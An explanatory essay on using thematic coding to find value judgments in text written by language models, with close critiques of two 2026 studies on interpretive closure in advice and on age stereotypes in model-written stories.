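# Thematic coding of model-generated text: finding the value judgments in what language models write

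## What thematic coding is, and what changes when a model wrote the text

Thematic coding is a way of analysing text in which a researcher attaches short labels to passages, groups the labels, and reports the patterns of meaning across the groups. Psychologists, sociologists and health researchers have used it for decades, mostly on interviews but also on newspapers, letters, websites and television talk shows. More recently, researchers have applied it to the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in answer to a written request (a prompt).

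Model output is interesting partly for what it takes for granted. Advice to speak to a difficult colleague in private contains a value judgment, since it treats one course of action as better than another. It may also rest on a social norm, which is a shared expectation about how people of some kind should behave. Here the norm might be that decent employees keep their quarrels away from the boss. Value judgments and norms are often left unstated, so a search for "should" or "wrong" will miss many of them. Somebody has to read the text and identify which ones it relies on. Thematic coding makes that reading somewhat more systematic, but it still depends on the reader's judgment.

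### From reading to themes

A code is a short label for what a passage does or assumes. *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) gives an example in which a woman called Kate explains why she has not changed her name. She and her partner thought about it half-heartedly, but there were too many papers to sign. The extract has two codes, "Talked about with partner" and "Too much hassle to change name". A theme is a broader pattern of meaning that brings together several codes and answers the research question.

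Open coding means labelling passages without a ready-made list of codes. It comes from grounded theory, a school of sociology that builds theories from field data. In *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, Glaser (1965) gave the basic rule, which is to code each incident under as many categories as fit and compare it with earlier incidents in the same category before going on. His data were nurses' remarks about dying patients. Remarks such as "He was so young" and "She had a full life" were coded as "social loss". Comparing them showed that nurses judged the loss by a patient's age, education and occupation, and revised their estimate as they learned more. Glaser also advised stopping after three or four codings in one category to write a memo while the idea is fresh.

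Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, define open coding as "the interpretive process by which data are broken down analytically". In their example, a patient spreads out the morning's activities and rests between shaving and bathing, which the analyst labels "pacing". The analyst labels other patients' remarks "self-medicating" and "watching one's diet", then groups all three under a more abstract heading because they all serve to keep an illness under control.

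Researchers seldom keep their first codes. In *The Coding Process and Its Challenges*, Holton describes starting her doctoral study with 155 codes, several of them repetitive. After more work she had 57, only 13 of them from the original list. One participant said they had enjoyed playing the court jester, sometimes in a cow suit. Holton first coded the remark as "Playful Participation", "Assumed Role" and "Feeling Energized", and later as "Igniting Passions". Merging codes this way makes them more useful but takes them further from the text, so a reader couldn't recover the original remark from "Igniting Passions" alone.

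Thematic analysis kept the coding and comparing but dropped the requirement to produce a theory. Braun and Clarke divided it into six phases, which they later renamed.

| Name in 2006 | Name in 2022 | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarizing yourself with your data | Familiarising yourself with the dataset | Reads everything, ideally before any coding, and notes first ideas |
| Generating initial codes | Coding | Labels features of interest across the whole data set and collects the passages under each code |
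| Searching for themes | Generating initial themes | Sorts the codes into candidate themes |
| Reviewing themes | Developing and reviewing themes | Checks each candidate against its own passages, then against the whole data set; splits, merges or drops it |
| Defining and naming themes | Refining, defining and naming themes | States in a couple of sentences what each theme covers |
| Producing the report | Writing up | Selects extracts and argues from them to the research question |

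Most of the renaming is tidying, but the change in the third row reflects a view about where themes come from. In *Everything changes… well some things do*, Braun and Clarke hold that the analyst generates themes, whereas "searching" suggested that themes were already in the text. They also insist on "phases" over "steps" because analysts go back and forth between them.

According to the 2006 paper, a passage may carry several codes or none. The analyst should keep a little of the surrounding text with each extract, and should keep passages that contradict the main story. A pattern doesn't have to reach a set frequency to count as a theme. In one of Clarke's studies, of 26 talk shows about lesbian and gay parents, the six key themes each appeared in between two and 22 shows.

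Many teams also write a codebook, which lists each code with a definition, decision rules and examples, so that several people can apply the codes in the same way. Codes can be inductive, drawn from the text itself, or deductive, taken from theory or earlier work. The difference is one of degree, because coders always bring some assumptions to the text.

Coding can cover only what a passage says outright (its semantic content) or also what it presupposes or implies (its latent content). Braun and Clarke commend a study by Frith and Gleeson in which 75 men wrote about their clothes. Many said they dressed for practicality, and the analysts interpreted those remarks in light of what society expects of men. Anyone who studies norms in model text will mostly want latent coding, which also depends more on the analyst's own judgment.

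### A worked example

The following answer is an invented reply to a user who asks what to do after a colleague presented the user's analysis to their manager as her own. The right-hand column gives a first attempt at coding each line, staying close to the answer's wording.

| Line | Invented model answer | First codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'm sorry this happened. It makes sense that you feel hurt. | Accepting the feeling |
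| 2 | Before you do anything, give yourself a day to calm down. | Delaying action until calm |
| 3 | Then ask her for a private talk, and describe what you saw without accusing her. | Talking privately first; avoiding accusation |
| 4 | She may not have realised that she left your name out. | Offering an innocent explanation |
| 5 | If it happens again, write down the dates and take the matter to your manager. | Keeping records; going to the manager only after a repeat |
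| 6 | Whatever you decide, try to protect the relationship, because you will need it after this project ends. | Preserving the relationship; giving a practical reason |

The coder then compares the codes and merges those that belong together. "Delaying action until calm" and "avoiding accusation" both describe advice to hide anger, so the coder merges them into "containing anger". "Talking privately first" and "going to the manager only after a repeat" are the first and last steps of one sequence, so they become "escalation as last resort".

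A codebook entry for that last code might read: *Definition:* the text advises involving a manager or another authority only after a private attempt has failed or the conduct has recurred. *Apply* when the text makes escalation conditional. *Do not apply* when it lists the manager as one option among several. *Example:* line 5. Without the exclusion, a second coder will mark every mention of a manager.

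Two careful readers would probably agree on the coding up to this point. In the latent step, an analyst notices that the user is told to calm down, choose their words, assume good faith, keep records and look after the relationship, while the colleague has nothing to do. The analyst then groups "containing anger", "offering an innocent explanation", "escalation as last resort" and "preserving the relationship" into a theme, *The wronged person keeps the peace*. The norm behind it would be that harmony at work matters more than prompt redress, and that the injured party bears the burden of maintaining that harmony.

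A second reader could reasonably object that the answer orders the options by their risk to the user. A private talk carries little risk and the user can always escalate later, whereas a complaint to a manager is hard to take back. The theme should then be something like *Protect yourself by starting small*. Line 6 supports this reading, since it recommends peace on grounds of the user's own future need, but line 4 supports the first reader's, because nothing in the question suggested an innocent mistake. The first reader can add that the idea that the colleague owes a correction is not in the answer, though this is weak evidence because the user asked only what the *user* should do.

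Braun and Clarke count it a fault when an analysis ignores obvious alternative readings, so a good write-up would include both of these readings and explain why the analyst prefers one. It would also need many more answers, because a single answer can suggest a theme but hardly support it. A heading such as "Ways to respond to a colleague" could not replace a theme, because it would group the same lines by subject without stating what they have in common. Braun and Clarke call such headings topic summaries and exclude them from their own version of the method, though other versions accept them.

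### Two standards of good work

Would it help to give the six lines to a second coder and count how often the two agree? Researchers are divided on this.

In the agreement tradition, good coding is coding that another trained person would reproduce. A team writes a codebook, perhaps after reading a sample. Two or more people then apply it independently to the same passages, someone calculates how often their codes match, and the team settles the remaining differences by discussion. MacPhail, Khoza and colleagues (2016), in *Process guidelines for establishing Intercoder Reliability in qualitative studies*, define intercoder reliability as the amount of agreement between coders on the codes they apply. Many teams report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

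Checking whether coders agree is useful even if a text has no single true reading. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) lists more systematic analysis and easier communication among the benefits, though it notes that some researchers consider the check inappropriate. A code that only its inventor can apply is poorly defined. Counts also depend on agreement, because if one coder finds "escalation as last resort" in 70 of 100 answers and another finds it in 40, readers can't learn much about the answers from either figure.

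Researchers in the reflexive tradition reject the test. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke (2020) call their own approach reflexive thematic analysis and describe demonstrating coding reliability within it as "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless". They argue that meaning depends on context and on the reader, so coding cannot be accurate or inaccurate in the way a measurement can, and the researcher's background is a resource for the analysis. Someone who once lost credit for their work and was told it was best to let it go may see the point of line 4 at once, while a professional mediator may see sound practice. Reflexive analysts are supposed to state which background they bring and use what it helps them notice.

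This standard is demanding in its own way. The 2020 paper lists twenty questions for journal editors to ask about a manuscript, including whether the authors say which type of thematic analysis they used and why, whether they acknowledge their personal and social standpoint, and whether each theme has a central idea. The 2006 checklist already required equal attention to every data item and ruled out themes that rest on a few vivid examples. A reflexive study can fail on any of these counts, but not because a second person would have coded the data differently.

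Braun and Clarke place what they call codebook approaches between the two. These use a structured list of codes but do not usually treat agreement between coders as the measure of quality. Grounded theorists differ in a similar way. Glaser wrote that his method was not designed to guarantee that two analysts would reach the same results. Corbin and Strauss, however, expected that another investigator with the same theoretical perspective, following the same rules under similar conditions, should arrive at the same general scheme.

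Agreement scores are hard to apply to open coding because coders invent their own labels and have no common list to agree on. In *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis*, Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024) propose pooling everyone's codes, merging those that mean the same thing, and measuring how much of the pool each coder covered and what each alone contributed. This treats a dissenting coder as a source of ideas rather than error. One weakness of the measure is that, in their own tests, a language model scored higher on coverage and novelty when they instructed it to produce far too many codes.

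The two sides seem to disagree less when different kinds of claim are separated. A study that reports how *often* something occurs in a set of answers needs to show that others can recognise it, and here the agreement tradition seems to have the better argument. A high agreement score is weaker support for a claim about what a recurring piece of advice *presupposes*. Two coders from the same office culture may agree perfectly because both regard the private talk as common sense and never code it as a norm. A statement of standpoint at least alerts readers to that danger, although it doesn't show how far another reader's codes would differ. Researchers often cite Braun and Clarke for their method and then report agreement between coders. Braun and Clarke object when researchers do this without noticing the conflict.

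### What changes when a model wrote the text

Researchers developed all of these procedures for human speech and writing, and most of them also work on model-generated text. Coders can label a chatbot's answer as easily as an interview. The source of the text is different, though, and that affects what a theme can be evidence of.

An interviewer can ask a participant what a remark meant, but model-generated text has no such person behind it. A researcher can send the model a further question, but the reply is more generated text, which also needs interpreting and has no special authority over the first answer. This problem is only partly new. Analysts have long coded newspapers and websites without speaking to the writers, but those writers had experiences and purposes that a reader could try to infer. Braun and Clarke distinguish a realist analysis, which treats language as a fairly direct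 expression of experience and motive, from a constructionist one, which examines the social conditions that make an account possible. A realist analysis of model text has no secure basis. A constructionist analysis fits better, because a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing and its advice may repeat assumptions that are common there. Careful authors therefore say that the text expresses a value, without claiming that the model holds it.

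The eliciting prompt, the request that produced the text, is also part of the data, because in most studies of this kind the texts did not exist until the researcher asked for them. Interview questions shape answers too, though less strongly. Braun and Clarke warn against presenting the questions put to participants as themes, since doing so involves no analysis. With a model, this mistake is easier to make and harder to see. If the prompt in the worked example had asked how to handle the matter "professionally", then "containing anger" would largely echo that word. Even the neutral version asked only about the user's next move, so the absence of the colleague's duties from the answers proved little. One remedy is to collect a human baseline by having people answer the same question and coding their answers in the same way. If their answers also omit the colleague's duties, the question probably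 caused the omission.

A more powerful remedy is to repeat the request, either unchanged or with one detail altered. Corbin and Strauss observed that in social research it is very difficult to recreate the original conditions of a study. A researcher can give a model the same prompt a hundred times, and the model will have no memory of the earlier attempts if each one starts a fresh conversation. Changing the prompt could help with the dispute over the worked example. In the new version, the colleague writes that she presented someone else's analysis as her own and asks what to do now. If the advice is to correct the record with the manager at once, the first reader's theme has much less support, because the model's text does assign duties to the wrongdoer when she is the one who asks. If the advice is to wait and see whether anyone minds, the theme has more support.

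Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a hundred runs of one prompt will differ, but often only slightly. They tend to make the same points in the same order, sometimes in the same sentences, so they can't be treated like interviews with a hundred people. If 90 of them recommend a private talk, the researcher has learned how reliably one model gives that advice in response to one prompt, but little about how it would advise on conflict in general. Glaser held that once a category is saturated, meaning that new incidents show nothing new about it, another incident of the same sort "only adds bulk to the coded data". Near copies reach that point very quickly, and the analyst may believe they understand the topic thoroughly when they have only exhausted what one prompt can produce. Near copies can also inflate an agreement score, because two coders who agree about a stock sentence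 will agree again each time it returns, and their single decision is counted dozens of times. Such a study therefore gains more from varying the prompts than from adding runs.

Finally, companies revise their models, sometimes without changing the name, and withdraw old ones. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) asked 25 software engineering researchers about using language models to help with thematic coding, and the risks the researchers raised included poor reproducibility and the speed at which models change. The same worry applies when a model wrote the text being coded. An interview can't be repeated exactly either, but nobody expects it to be, whereas a prompt is so easy to resend that people may assume anyone can check the result later. To make a check possible, a study has to record the exact model version, the date, the settings and the full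 prompt, and keep every output. Once the model has been withdrawn, other researchers can still recode the stored answers and dispute the themes, but they can't ask the model new questions.

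## Answers about ambiguous social situations, coded by one researcher

People often ask a chatbot what somebody else meant. A supervisor has turned cold, or a text message has gone unanswered for two days, and the known facts can't explain why. An answer that offers an explanation anyway rests on an implicit value judgment that a coherent story and a next step will serve the user better than an open question.

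Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, checked 72 answers for what they call interpretive closure, in which an answer makes an unsettled situation look settled. They put 24 prompts once each to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. The prompts described early-stage romances, teachers and students, workplace hierarchies and ambiguous friendships, half in the first person and half in the third. By their count, 63 answers (87.5%) reached interpretive closure and 9 (12.5%) preserved uncertainty.

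Newer models have since replaced all three. OpenAI (2026) withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two months before the study appeared, though developers could still use it then. Claude Opus and Gemini Flash are lines of models, each with several versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists even Opus 4.5 for retirement in January 2027, with Opus 5.5 as the replacement, and Google had reached version 3.8 of Flash by September 2026. The counts therefore describe an earlier generation and may not hold for current models.

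### Three codes and a strict rule

The first author coded the answers, starting with open coding. This produced few enough labels to consolidate into a short scheme, which the team refined in discussion. Each answer could receive any of three codes. "Narrative closure" marks an answer that settles on a single story about what happened, for instance by adopting the narrator's account or reversing it. "Normative advice under uncertainty" marks an answer that recommends what to do even though the other person's meaning is unknown. "False epistemic signaling" marks hedged language that still supports one conclusion.

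The hedging code depends most on latent content. An answer may begin with an admission that nobody can know why the supervisor has changed, while the rest is about how stressed supervisors behave. Yuan and colleagues wanted to capture the emphasis after this admission.

The codes set a strict standard for preserving uncertainty, because an answer that shows any of the three patterns counts as closed. An answer can receive more than one code, and the counts show heavy overlap.

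| Pattern | Answers out of 72 | Closure rate if only this pattern counted |
|---|---|---|
| Normative advice under uncertainty | 63 | 87.5% |
| False epistemic signaling | 63 | 87.5% |
| Narrative closure | 29 | 40.3% |

### Which code produces the 87.5%

Of the 72 answers, 63 gave advice and 9 preserved uncertainty. Under the strict rule no answer can be in both groups, so the advice code alone separates the closed answers from the open ones. Without the other two codes, the share of closed answers would still be 87.5%.

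The hedging code also has 63 answers, and by the same reasoning they must be the same 63. The headline figure would therefore have been identical if the researchers had never coded for advice, so it shouldn't be read as only a count of answers containing advice. The two codes have quite different definitions, but they matched in all 72 answers. The 63 answers that gave advice also leaned towards one reading of the situation, and the other nine gave no advice and treated the possible readings evenly.

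The models may really have behaved this uniformly, since an answer that recommends a course of action usually needs an interpretation of the situation to justify it. Or the coder may have taken advice as a sign that the answer favoured one interpretation, in which case both codes record the same judgment. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

Suppose a user describes a supervisor's curt messages, and the model replies: "She may be under pressure, she may be unhappy with something you did, or she may just write short messages. What you describe fits all of these. You could ask her whether she would like you to do anything differently." The strict rule treats any advice as closure, so the last sentence makes this answer closed. A looser definition would count advice as closure only when it makes sense under just one of the explanations. Asking the supervisor is reasonable whichever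 explanation is true, so the answer would then preserve uncertainty. If the last sentence had been "Give her some space until the pressure eases", the answer would be closed under both definitions, because that advice assumes she is under pressure.

Yuan and colleagues give some support to the looser definition themselves. They suggest that designers have assistants avoid "action recommendations that presuppose a single unverified reading" and ask which response would protect the user whatever the other person intended. By their own standards, advice based on that question would be good practice. The strict rule can still be defended, because even the suggestion to ask the supervisor presumes that something needs doing and that the junior person should do it. A user who came to understand an event leaves with a task. That presumption is worth coding in a study of norms, but it differs from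 deciding what the supervisor meant, and the study counts both in a single percentage.

The finding that most answers close the question depends on how closing is defined. Of the 72 answers, 29 settled on a single story and would count as closed on almost any definition. Another 34 gave advice and hedged towards one reading without settling on a story. If a reader took all of those hedges at face value and accepted all the advice as neutral, 43 of the 72 answers (60%) would preserve uncertainty and the finding would reverse. This is an extreme case, and a careful reader would probably still count many of the 34 as closed. Even without them, the other 29 support the weaker claim that many answers close the question.

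### Small numbers, and smaller ones within them

Even with the definitions fixed, 9 out of 72 is an imprecise estimate. Its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 22%, which puts the closure rate between 78% and 93%. This interval treats the 72 answers as independent, but three models answered each prompt. If the three models always agreed on a given prompt, the study would effectively have 24 observations, and the interval would widen to roughly 4% to 31%. Neither interval accounts for coding errors, or for the researchers choosing the situations rather than sampling them at random from what users ask.

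The comparisons within the 72 are more interesting for a study of norms, but they rest on less data. Answers to first-person accounts more often aligned with the narrator, while answers to third-person accounts were more detached, even when the situations were comparable. In the school and workplace prompts, first-person narrators often received support, whereas third-person versions more often led to a reinterpretation or reversal of the story. One possible norm behind this is that a person in authority deserves the benefit of the doubt unless the injured party is the one asking. Yuan and colleagues ask whether models' sympathy depends on a person's rank, but say that their data set is too small to show that models side with authority.

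A more ordinary explanation is that a friend would comfort someone who says "my teacher ignored me", but would only try to work out what happened if told about a teacher and a student. The answers could therefore differ without reflecting any view about teachers. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the narrator as the person ignored but reverse the ranks, so that a teacher reports being ignored by a student.

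In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a related result. They gave eight other models 604 short first-person accounts of ambiguous encounters. Negative explanations outnumbered positive ones overall, 30% to 18%, but among explanations that concerned the other person's attitude to the narrator, positive ones outnumbered negative ones, 18% to 10%. So here too the answers were kinder where the narrator was concerned. This kindness is reassurance, which differs from alignment. When a user suspects a slight, alignment means agreeing that it was one, while reassurance means saying it probably wasn't. The accounts left out the narrator's own guesses, so the models had little to align with.

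Yuan and colleagues found that the three models differed in style but all tended to resolve the ambiguity. Each model produced only 24 answers. If one had preserved uncertainty five times and another once, a gap that large would still arise by chance almost one time in five. The study can support the claim that closure occurred in all three companies' models, but ranking the models would require far more answers.

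### What one coder can support

Nobody has reported how often a second person would have assigned the same codes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and call for multiple coders and a formal reliability analysis in later work. Their practice was not unusual in research on computer-supported cooperative work, the field they address. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, examined 251 qualitative papers from two leading conferences and found agreement scores in 32 (12.7%). Of the 121 papers that gave the number of analysts, 25 had only one analyst.

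Their guidelines recommend an agreement score when people apply a finished codebook or report quantitative results, but not for a single researcher or while the codes are still taking shape. The early stage of *What Did They Mean?*, in which one reader noticed that hedged answers could still push towards a conclusion, didn't need a second coder. The later stage needed one because it turned that observation into a count, 63 out of 72.

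McDonald and colleagues made a similar distinction in their own coding. They measured agreement on which papers counted as qualitative, because two people could interpret that rule differently. They didn't measure it on whether a paper reported a particular statistic, since coders only had to check whether the statistic was there. Whether an answer's hedging "still supports one conclusion" is open to interpretation, like the rule for qualitative papers.

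It is hard to say how much a second coder would have disagreed, and the closest evidence is mixed. In *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous remarks such as sarcasm and passive aggression, three trained annotators independently labelled every scenario. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.06 and 0.25 depending on the type of remark, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. Labels from a single annotator would not have shown this disagreement. *CEI* describes the low agreement as expected, since such remarks allow several valid readings.

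However, those annotators were interpreting the remarks themselves. The coder in *What Did They Mean?* judged how an answer handled an ambiguous situation, which may be easier to agree on. Fong and colleagues had two psychologists check a sample of the labels that a language model had assigned to answers, such as how certain an explanation sounded. Agreement on the categorical labels was 0.82. This suggests that people can recognise features of an answer fairly consistently when they have a written rubric, although the figure pools several kinds of label, some of them simpler than false epistemic signaling. I think agreement on Yuan's codes would probably fall somewhere between 0.06 and 0.82.

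One coder can establish that a pattern exists, if the report shows enough of the text for readers to recognise it, and can define the pattern so that others can test it. One coder's percentages are much less reliable, because they depend on where that person drew the line in doubtful cases. The evidence for a difference between first-person and third-person accounts is weaker still, because a coder who expects alignment in first-person cases can't easily avoid recognising them when the answers are addressed to "you".

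### The request behind the answers

Each model also received a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, asking it to help interpret the situation. A model that offered an interpretation was following that instruction, so the 87.5% may reflect compliance as much as any tendency to close questions unprompted.

Fong and colleagues, by contrast, first asked the model for as many distinct, plausible explanations as it could produce, in a numbered list with a sentence for each. The model worded only 4.8% of these explanations with high certainty. Certainty rose after three further messages, in which the user added no new facts but kept returning to the event and finally asked for a clear answer. The models and codes differ from those of Yuan and colleagues, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing. Still, the figures make it plausible that asking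 for a list would have produced many more open answers to the 24 prompts, with much less advice.

The original design has some justification, because people who bring such a story to a chatbot usually do want help interpreting it, and the instruction to help did not require a model to pick one explanation. A model could have set out several readings and said what evidence was missing. The fair conclusion is that, when asked to help interpret such a story, these models rarely left the matter open.

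Having only one answer per prompt is less of a problem for the overall count, where varied prompts matter more than repeated runs. But it weakens any comparison between two versions of a story, because a second run of the same version might also have produced a different answer.

### Publishing the coded answers

Yuan and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and say they did not aim to estimate how common closure is. By that standard it succeeds, because it names a pattern and gives others the means to look for it. The precise percentage in the abstract encourages readers to draw a stronger conclusion, but the researchers also released the 24 prompts, the raw answers, the coding scheme and the codes assigned to each answer, so a critic can challenge that conclusion.

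With these files, two new coders could label all 72 answers without seeing the original codes, then report how often they agree with each other and with the first author. They could split the advice code into advice that fits every reading and advice that assumes one, and check the hedging code in the same way. A revised definition would most affect the 34 answers that contain hedging and advice but don't settle on a story. If most of those are still coded as closed, the original finding would be considerably stronger than it was with one coder.

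## Stories about older people, coded by a team

One way to avoid relying on a single coder is to have several people read the same texts. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did this with short stories in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*. Stories rarely recommend anything, so coders have to infer their norms from who the protagonist is, what goes wrong and who puts it right.

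The five researchers collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which now have successors. Every prompt followed one template: *Generate a 500 word story about [factor] for [age condition].* The factor was one of 22 everyday subjects, such as debt repayment, making friends or online banking. The age condition was "an older adult", "a younger adult" or "a person". Each model answered each prompt three times, which gave 198 stories per condition.

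Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that the word "for" is a weakness, because a story for an older adult could mean one written for an older reader. The protagonists' ages still mostly matched the condition. But a writer with an older reader in mind might explain and reassure more, so some of the patterns below may reflect how the models write for older readers as well as how they portray older characters.

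### Eighteen stories together, 126 apart

All five authors began by independently open-coding the 18 stories on one subject, automated systems (three models, two ages and three repeats). They compared their codes, settled differences in meetings and wrote a shared codebook, adding codes from earlier research on ageism (prejudice and stereotyping based on age). Then they divided up the other 21 subjects. The repeats had looked very similar, so for these subjects they generally read only the first story for each model and age, a total of 126 stories (21 × 3 × 2).

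By this description, people read about 144 of the 396 stories with a specified age, or 36%. Nobody hand-coded the other 252, or any of the 198 stories for "a person". Skipping near copies saves effort and loses little information, but the team had checked how similar the repeats were for only one subject.

The meetings probably improved the codebook, but they don't show that the five coders would apply it in the same way. McDonald and colleagues distinguish agreement, which coders reach by talking through their differences, from reliability, which they demonstrate by independently giving the same passage the same code. Sojib and colleagues describe agreement but give no reliability figure. After they divided the subjects, apparently only one person coded each story, and the group discussed the codes to refine them. For 126 of the 144 stories, the design is therefore closer to single-coder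 work than "coded by a team" suggests.

Dividing the work by subject also means that apparent differences between subjects could come from differences between coders. If the person who read the banking stories was quick to notice helplessness, models would seem to portray older people as helpless when writing about banking. The team could have tested this by having all five coders independently apply the finished codebook to a second subject, which would have meant reading another 18 stories.

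*Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* (Halpin, 2025) describes weaknesses of coding meetings, based on experience in several teams. In one team, a medical illustrator often deferred to a more senior researcher. In another, coders gave way on one passage to win support on another, and rarely wrote this down. Nothing suggests that Sojib's team did either, but readers can't check because they see only the agreed result. Halpin recommends comparing codes anonymously before any discussion and keeping a log of disagreements. A log would be especially useful in a study of norms, because the norm is probably least certain in the passages on which the five readers disagreed.

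### The five themes

The team compared stories for older and younger adults and found five main patterns.

| Theme | In stories for older adults | In stories for younger adults |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and memory | A widower's home is "less like a home and more like a vast, quiet museum" | A lonely character has moved away and misses "hallway hellos, lab partners" |
| Familiar routine | Miriam keeps a monthly ledger, "a habit her mother had taught her" | A logistics worker explores automation out of "a spark of curiosity" |
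| Technology as a way to stay independent | A granddaughter introduces devices that "remind you about your pills" | An analyst teaches himself programming in his lunch breaks |
| Protection that takes over decisions | A daughter decides to renovate her father's home: "It's for your safety, Dad" | A mentor calls professional development "a map you redraw" |
| Praise that presupposes decline | "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change" | No example given |

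The theme of routine shows why open coding was useful. Earlier research on models' shorter answers had identified resistance to change as a stereotype of older people, and a coder looking only for that stereotype would have misread several of these stories. When an automated logistics system fails, an older character called Arthur replies, "The sensors are down, but the roads aren't", and proposes a solution based on his experience. He isn't resisting change, although his competence comes entirely from his past.

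The theme of protection has weaker support. Besides the daughter, the published examples are a refrigerator that announces "I have locked the protein drawer for your protection" and a woman who feels like "a guest in her own life". All three come from stories about automated systems, a subject that lends itself to plots in which machines act without permission. The team also built its codebook on that subject. The contrasting example for younger adults comes from professional development, where such a plot would be out of place. A fairer comparison would use the nine stories about younger adults and automated systems, which the team had also read. If machines overrule the 23-year-olds in those stories too, the theme is about automation rather than age.

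### How praise can presuppose decline

The sentence about Margaret is friendly, and software that scores tone would probably rate it as positive. It states that Margaret has reached a certain age and is eager for change. The word "despite" implies that her age would normally make her reluctant. This assumption is never defended in the story, and a reader could deny that Margaret was eager without questioning it.

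Readers understand "Despite her age" because they can supply the unstated expectation that older people have finished with ambition. "Despite her brown hair, Margaret was eager to make a change" would puzzle them, because they know of no reason why hair colour would matter. The value judgment is that an exception to the expectation deserves admiration. Sojib and colleagues connect such passages to benevolent ageism, in which people treat older adults warmly but assume they are less capable.

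Other examples of this theme are more doubtful. In a GPT-5 story, a woman "learned how to present with confidence without apologizing for her age". The prejudice may be her workplace's, and the story may be criticising it. A codebook could apply the code only when the narration presents age as an obstacle, and not when a character faces other people's assumptions. Margaret's sentence would still qualify, but the GPT-5 passage might not.

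The prompt is also partly responsible. It specified nothing about the person except age, so a story that ignored age would have seemed to miss the point. The protagonist's age was explicit in 74% of the stories for older adults and 66% of those for younger adults, but in only 24% of those for "a person". The prompt can explain why Margaret's age comes up, but not why it counts against her. It would help to know how often younger characters succeed "despite" their youth. If they do so as often as older characters succeed "despite" their age, the stories treat any specified age as a handicap.

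### Setting the themes beside the counts

Sojib and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, code all 594 stories for who solved the central problem and whether anyone gave the protagonist substantial help. They did not tell it which model had written each story or which age the prompt had named. The reliability of model coders is a separate question.

Across the three models, younger characters helped in about 55% of the stories about older adults. Older protagonists solved their own problem in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results for individual models are more informative. In each cell, the figure for younger protagonists comes first, and the last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

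| Share of stories (younger / older) | Gemini | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist solves the problem | 58% / 58% | 48% / 47% | 64% / 33% |
| Help from another generation | 25% / 41% | 48% / 76% | 19% / 50% |
| Help from a peer | 31% / 8% | 32% / 0% | 26% / 17% |
| Help from either | 56% / 49% | 80% / 76% | 45% / 67% |

In the Gemini and GPT-5 stories, older protagonists received help slightly less often than younger ones. Their helpers tended to be younger than they were, which is partly unavoidable because most of the people a 72-year-old meets are younger. But that doesn't explain why, in the GPT-5 stories where the coder could tell the helper's age, no older protagonist received substantial help from a friend or spouse of similar age. The counts give only mixed support to the idea that older people are cast as needing help. They better support a narrower theme, that older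 people in these stories have few useful friends, which also fits the theme of loss.

Only Llama, the oldest of the three models, shows a gap in problem-solving, and its gap is large, so the pooled figures of 46% and 57% describe none of the three well. About 30 of the Llama stories also contained long, repetitive passages, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about newer models. Protagonists in the stories for "a person" solved their own problem most often, in 68% of cases, so naming either age went with less self-reliance.

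### When the theme is vivid and the count is weak

Quantitative and qualitative results have also conflicted in health research. In *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*, Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006) tested whether advice on claiming welfare benefits improved the lives of people over 60. Measurements of 126 participants showed almost no effect on health or social outcomes, while interviews with 25 of them described wide-ranging benefits. Without favoring either result, the researchers examined the quality of each data set, whether the people interviewed resembled the rest, and whether the two methods measured the same thing. They concluded that the results conflicted largely because the methods measured different things, as the standard questionnaires missed benefits such as being able to afford paid help. *Beyond integration*, a framework for studies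 that combine methods, likewise recommends checking whether both parts address the same concept before treating a conflict as a failure.

In Sojib's study, the theme of protection concerns who makes decisions, while the count concerns who solves the central problem. An older man could solve the problem in a story without having made the decisions, for example by repairing the heating in a house that his daughter had renovated against his wishes. The weak difference in problem-solving therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theme.

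This defence is easy to abuse, because an analyst can answer any disappointing count by saying that the theme meant something subtler. To prevent this, the team could decide in advance which result would count against the theme. For example, they could code all 396 stories for whether another character or a device makes a decision about the protagonist's life without asking. If this happened as often to younger protagonists as to older ones, they would have to drop the theme or limit it to a few stories.

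In describing their themes, Sojib and colleagues write that older adults were "often" portrayed through loss and "frequently" positioned as recipients of care. Quotations can't establish these claims about frequency. Some of the missing counts may already exist, because the instructions to Claude also asked it to mark nine age stereotypes, including loneliness, dwelling on the past, difficulty with technology and dependence on others. The study doesn't report those results, although they are relevant to most of the five themes. For now, the quotations show that the patterns occur, but "often" is based mainly on the team's impression of the 144 stories they read.

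### Sixty-four Arthurs

In Gemini's stories, 64 of the 66 older protagonists were named Arthur. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measure this kind of repetition as the probability that two characters picked at random share a name. A name that occurs *c* times among *N* characters adds *c*(*c* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1) to the total, so Arthur adds (64 × 63) / (66 × 65), or 0.94. In their tests of 20 models, the average with an ordinary prompt was about 0.07. They counted all named characters in varied stories, so a set of protagonists of similar age should score higher, but 0.94 is still extreme.

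The 64 Arthurs all came from one model, so, like repeated advice from one chatbot, they can't be counted as the choices of 64 separate people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that one model's outputs all depend on the same training and internal parameters. The Arthurs are therefore good evidence about Gemini 3 Flash but poor evidence about language models in general.

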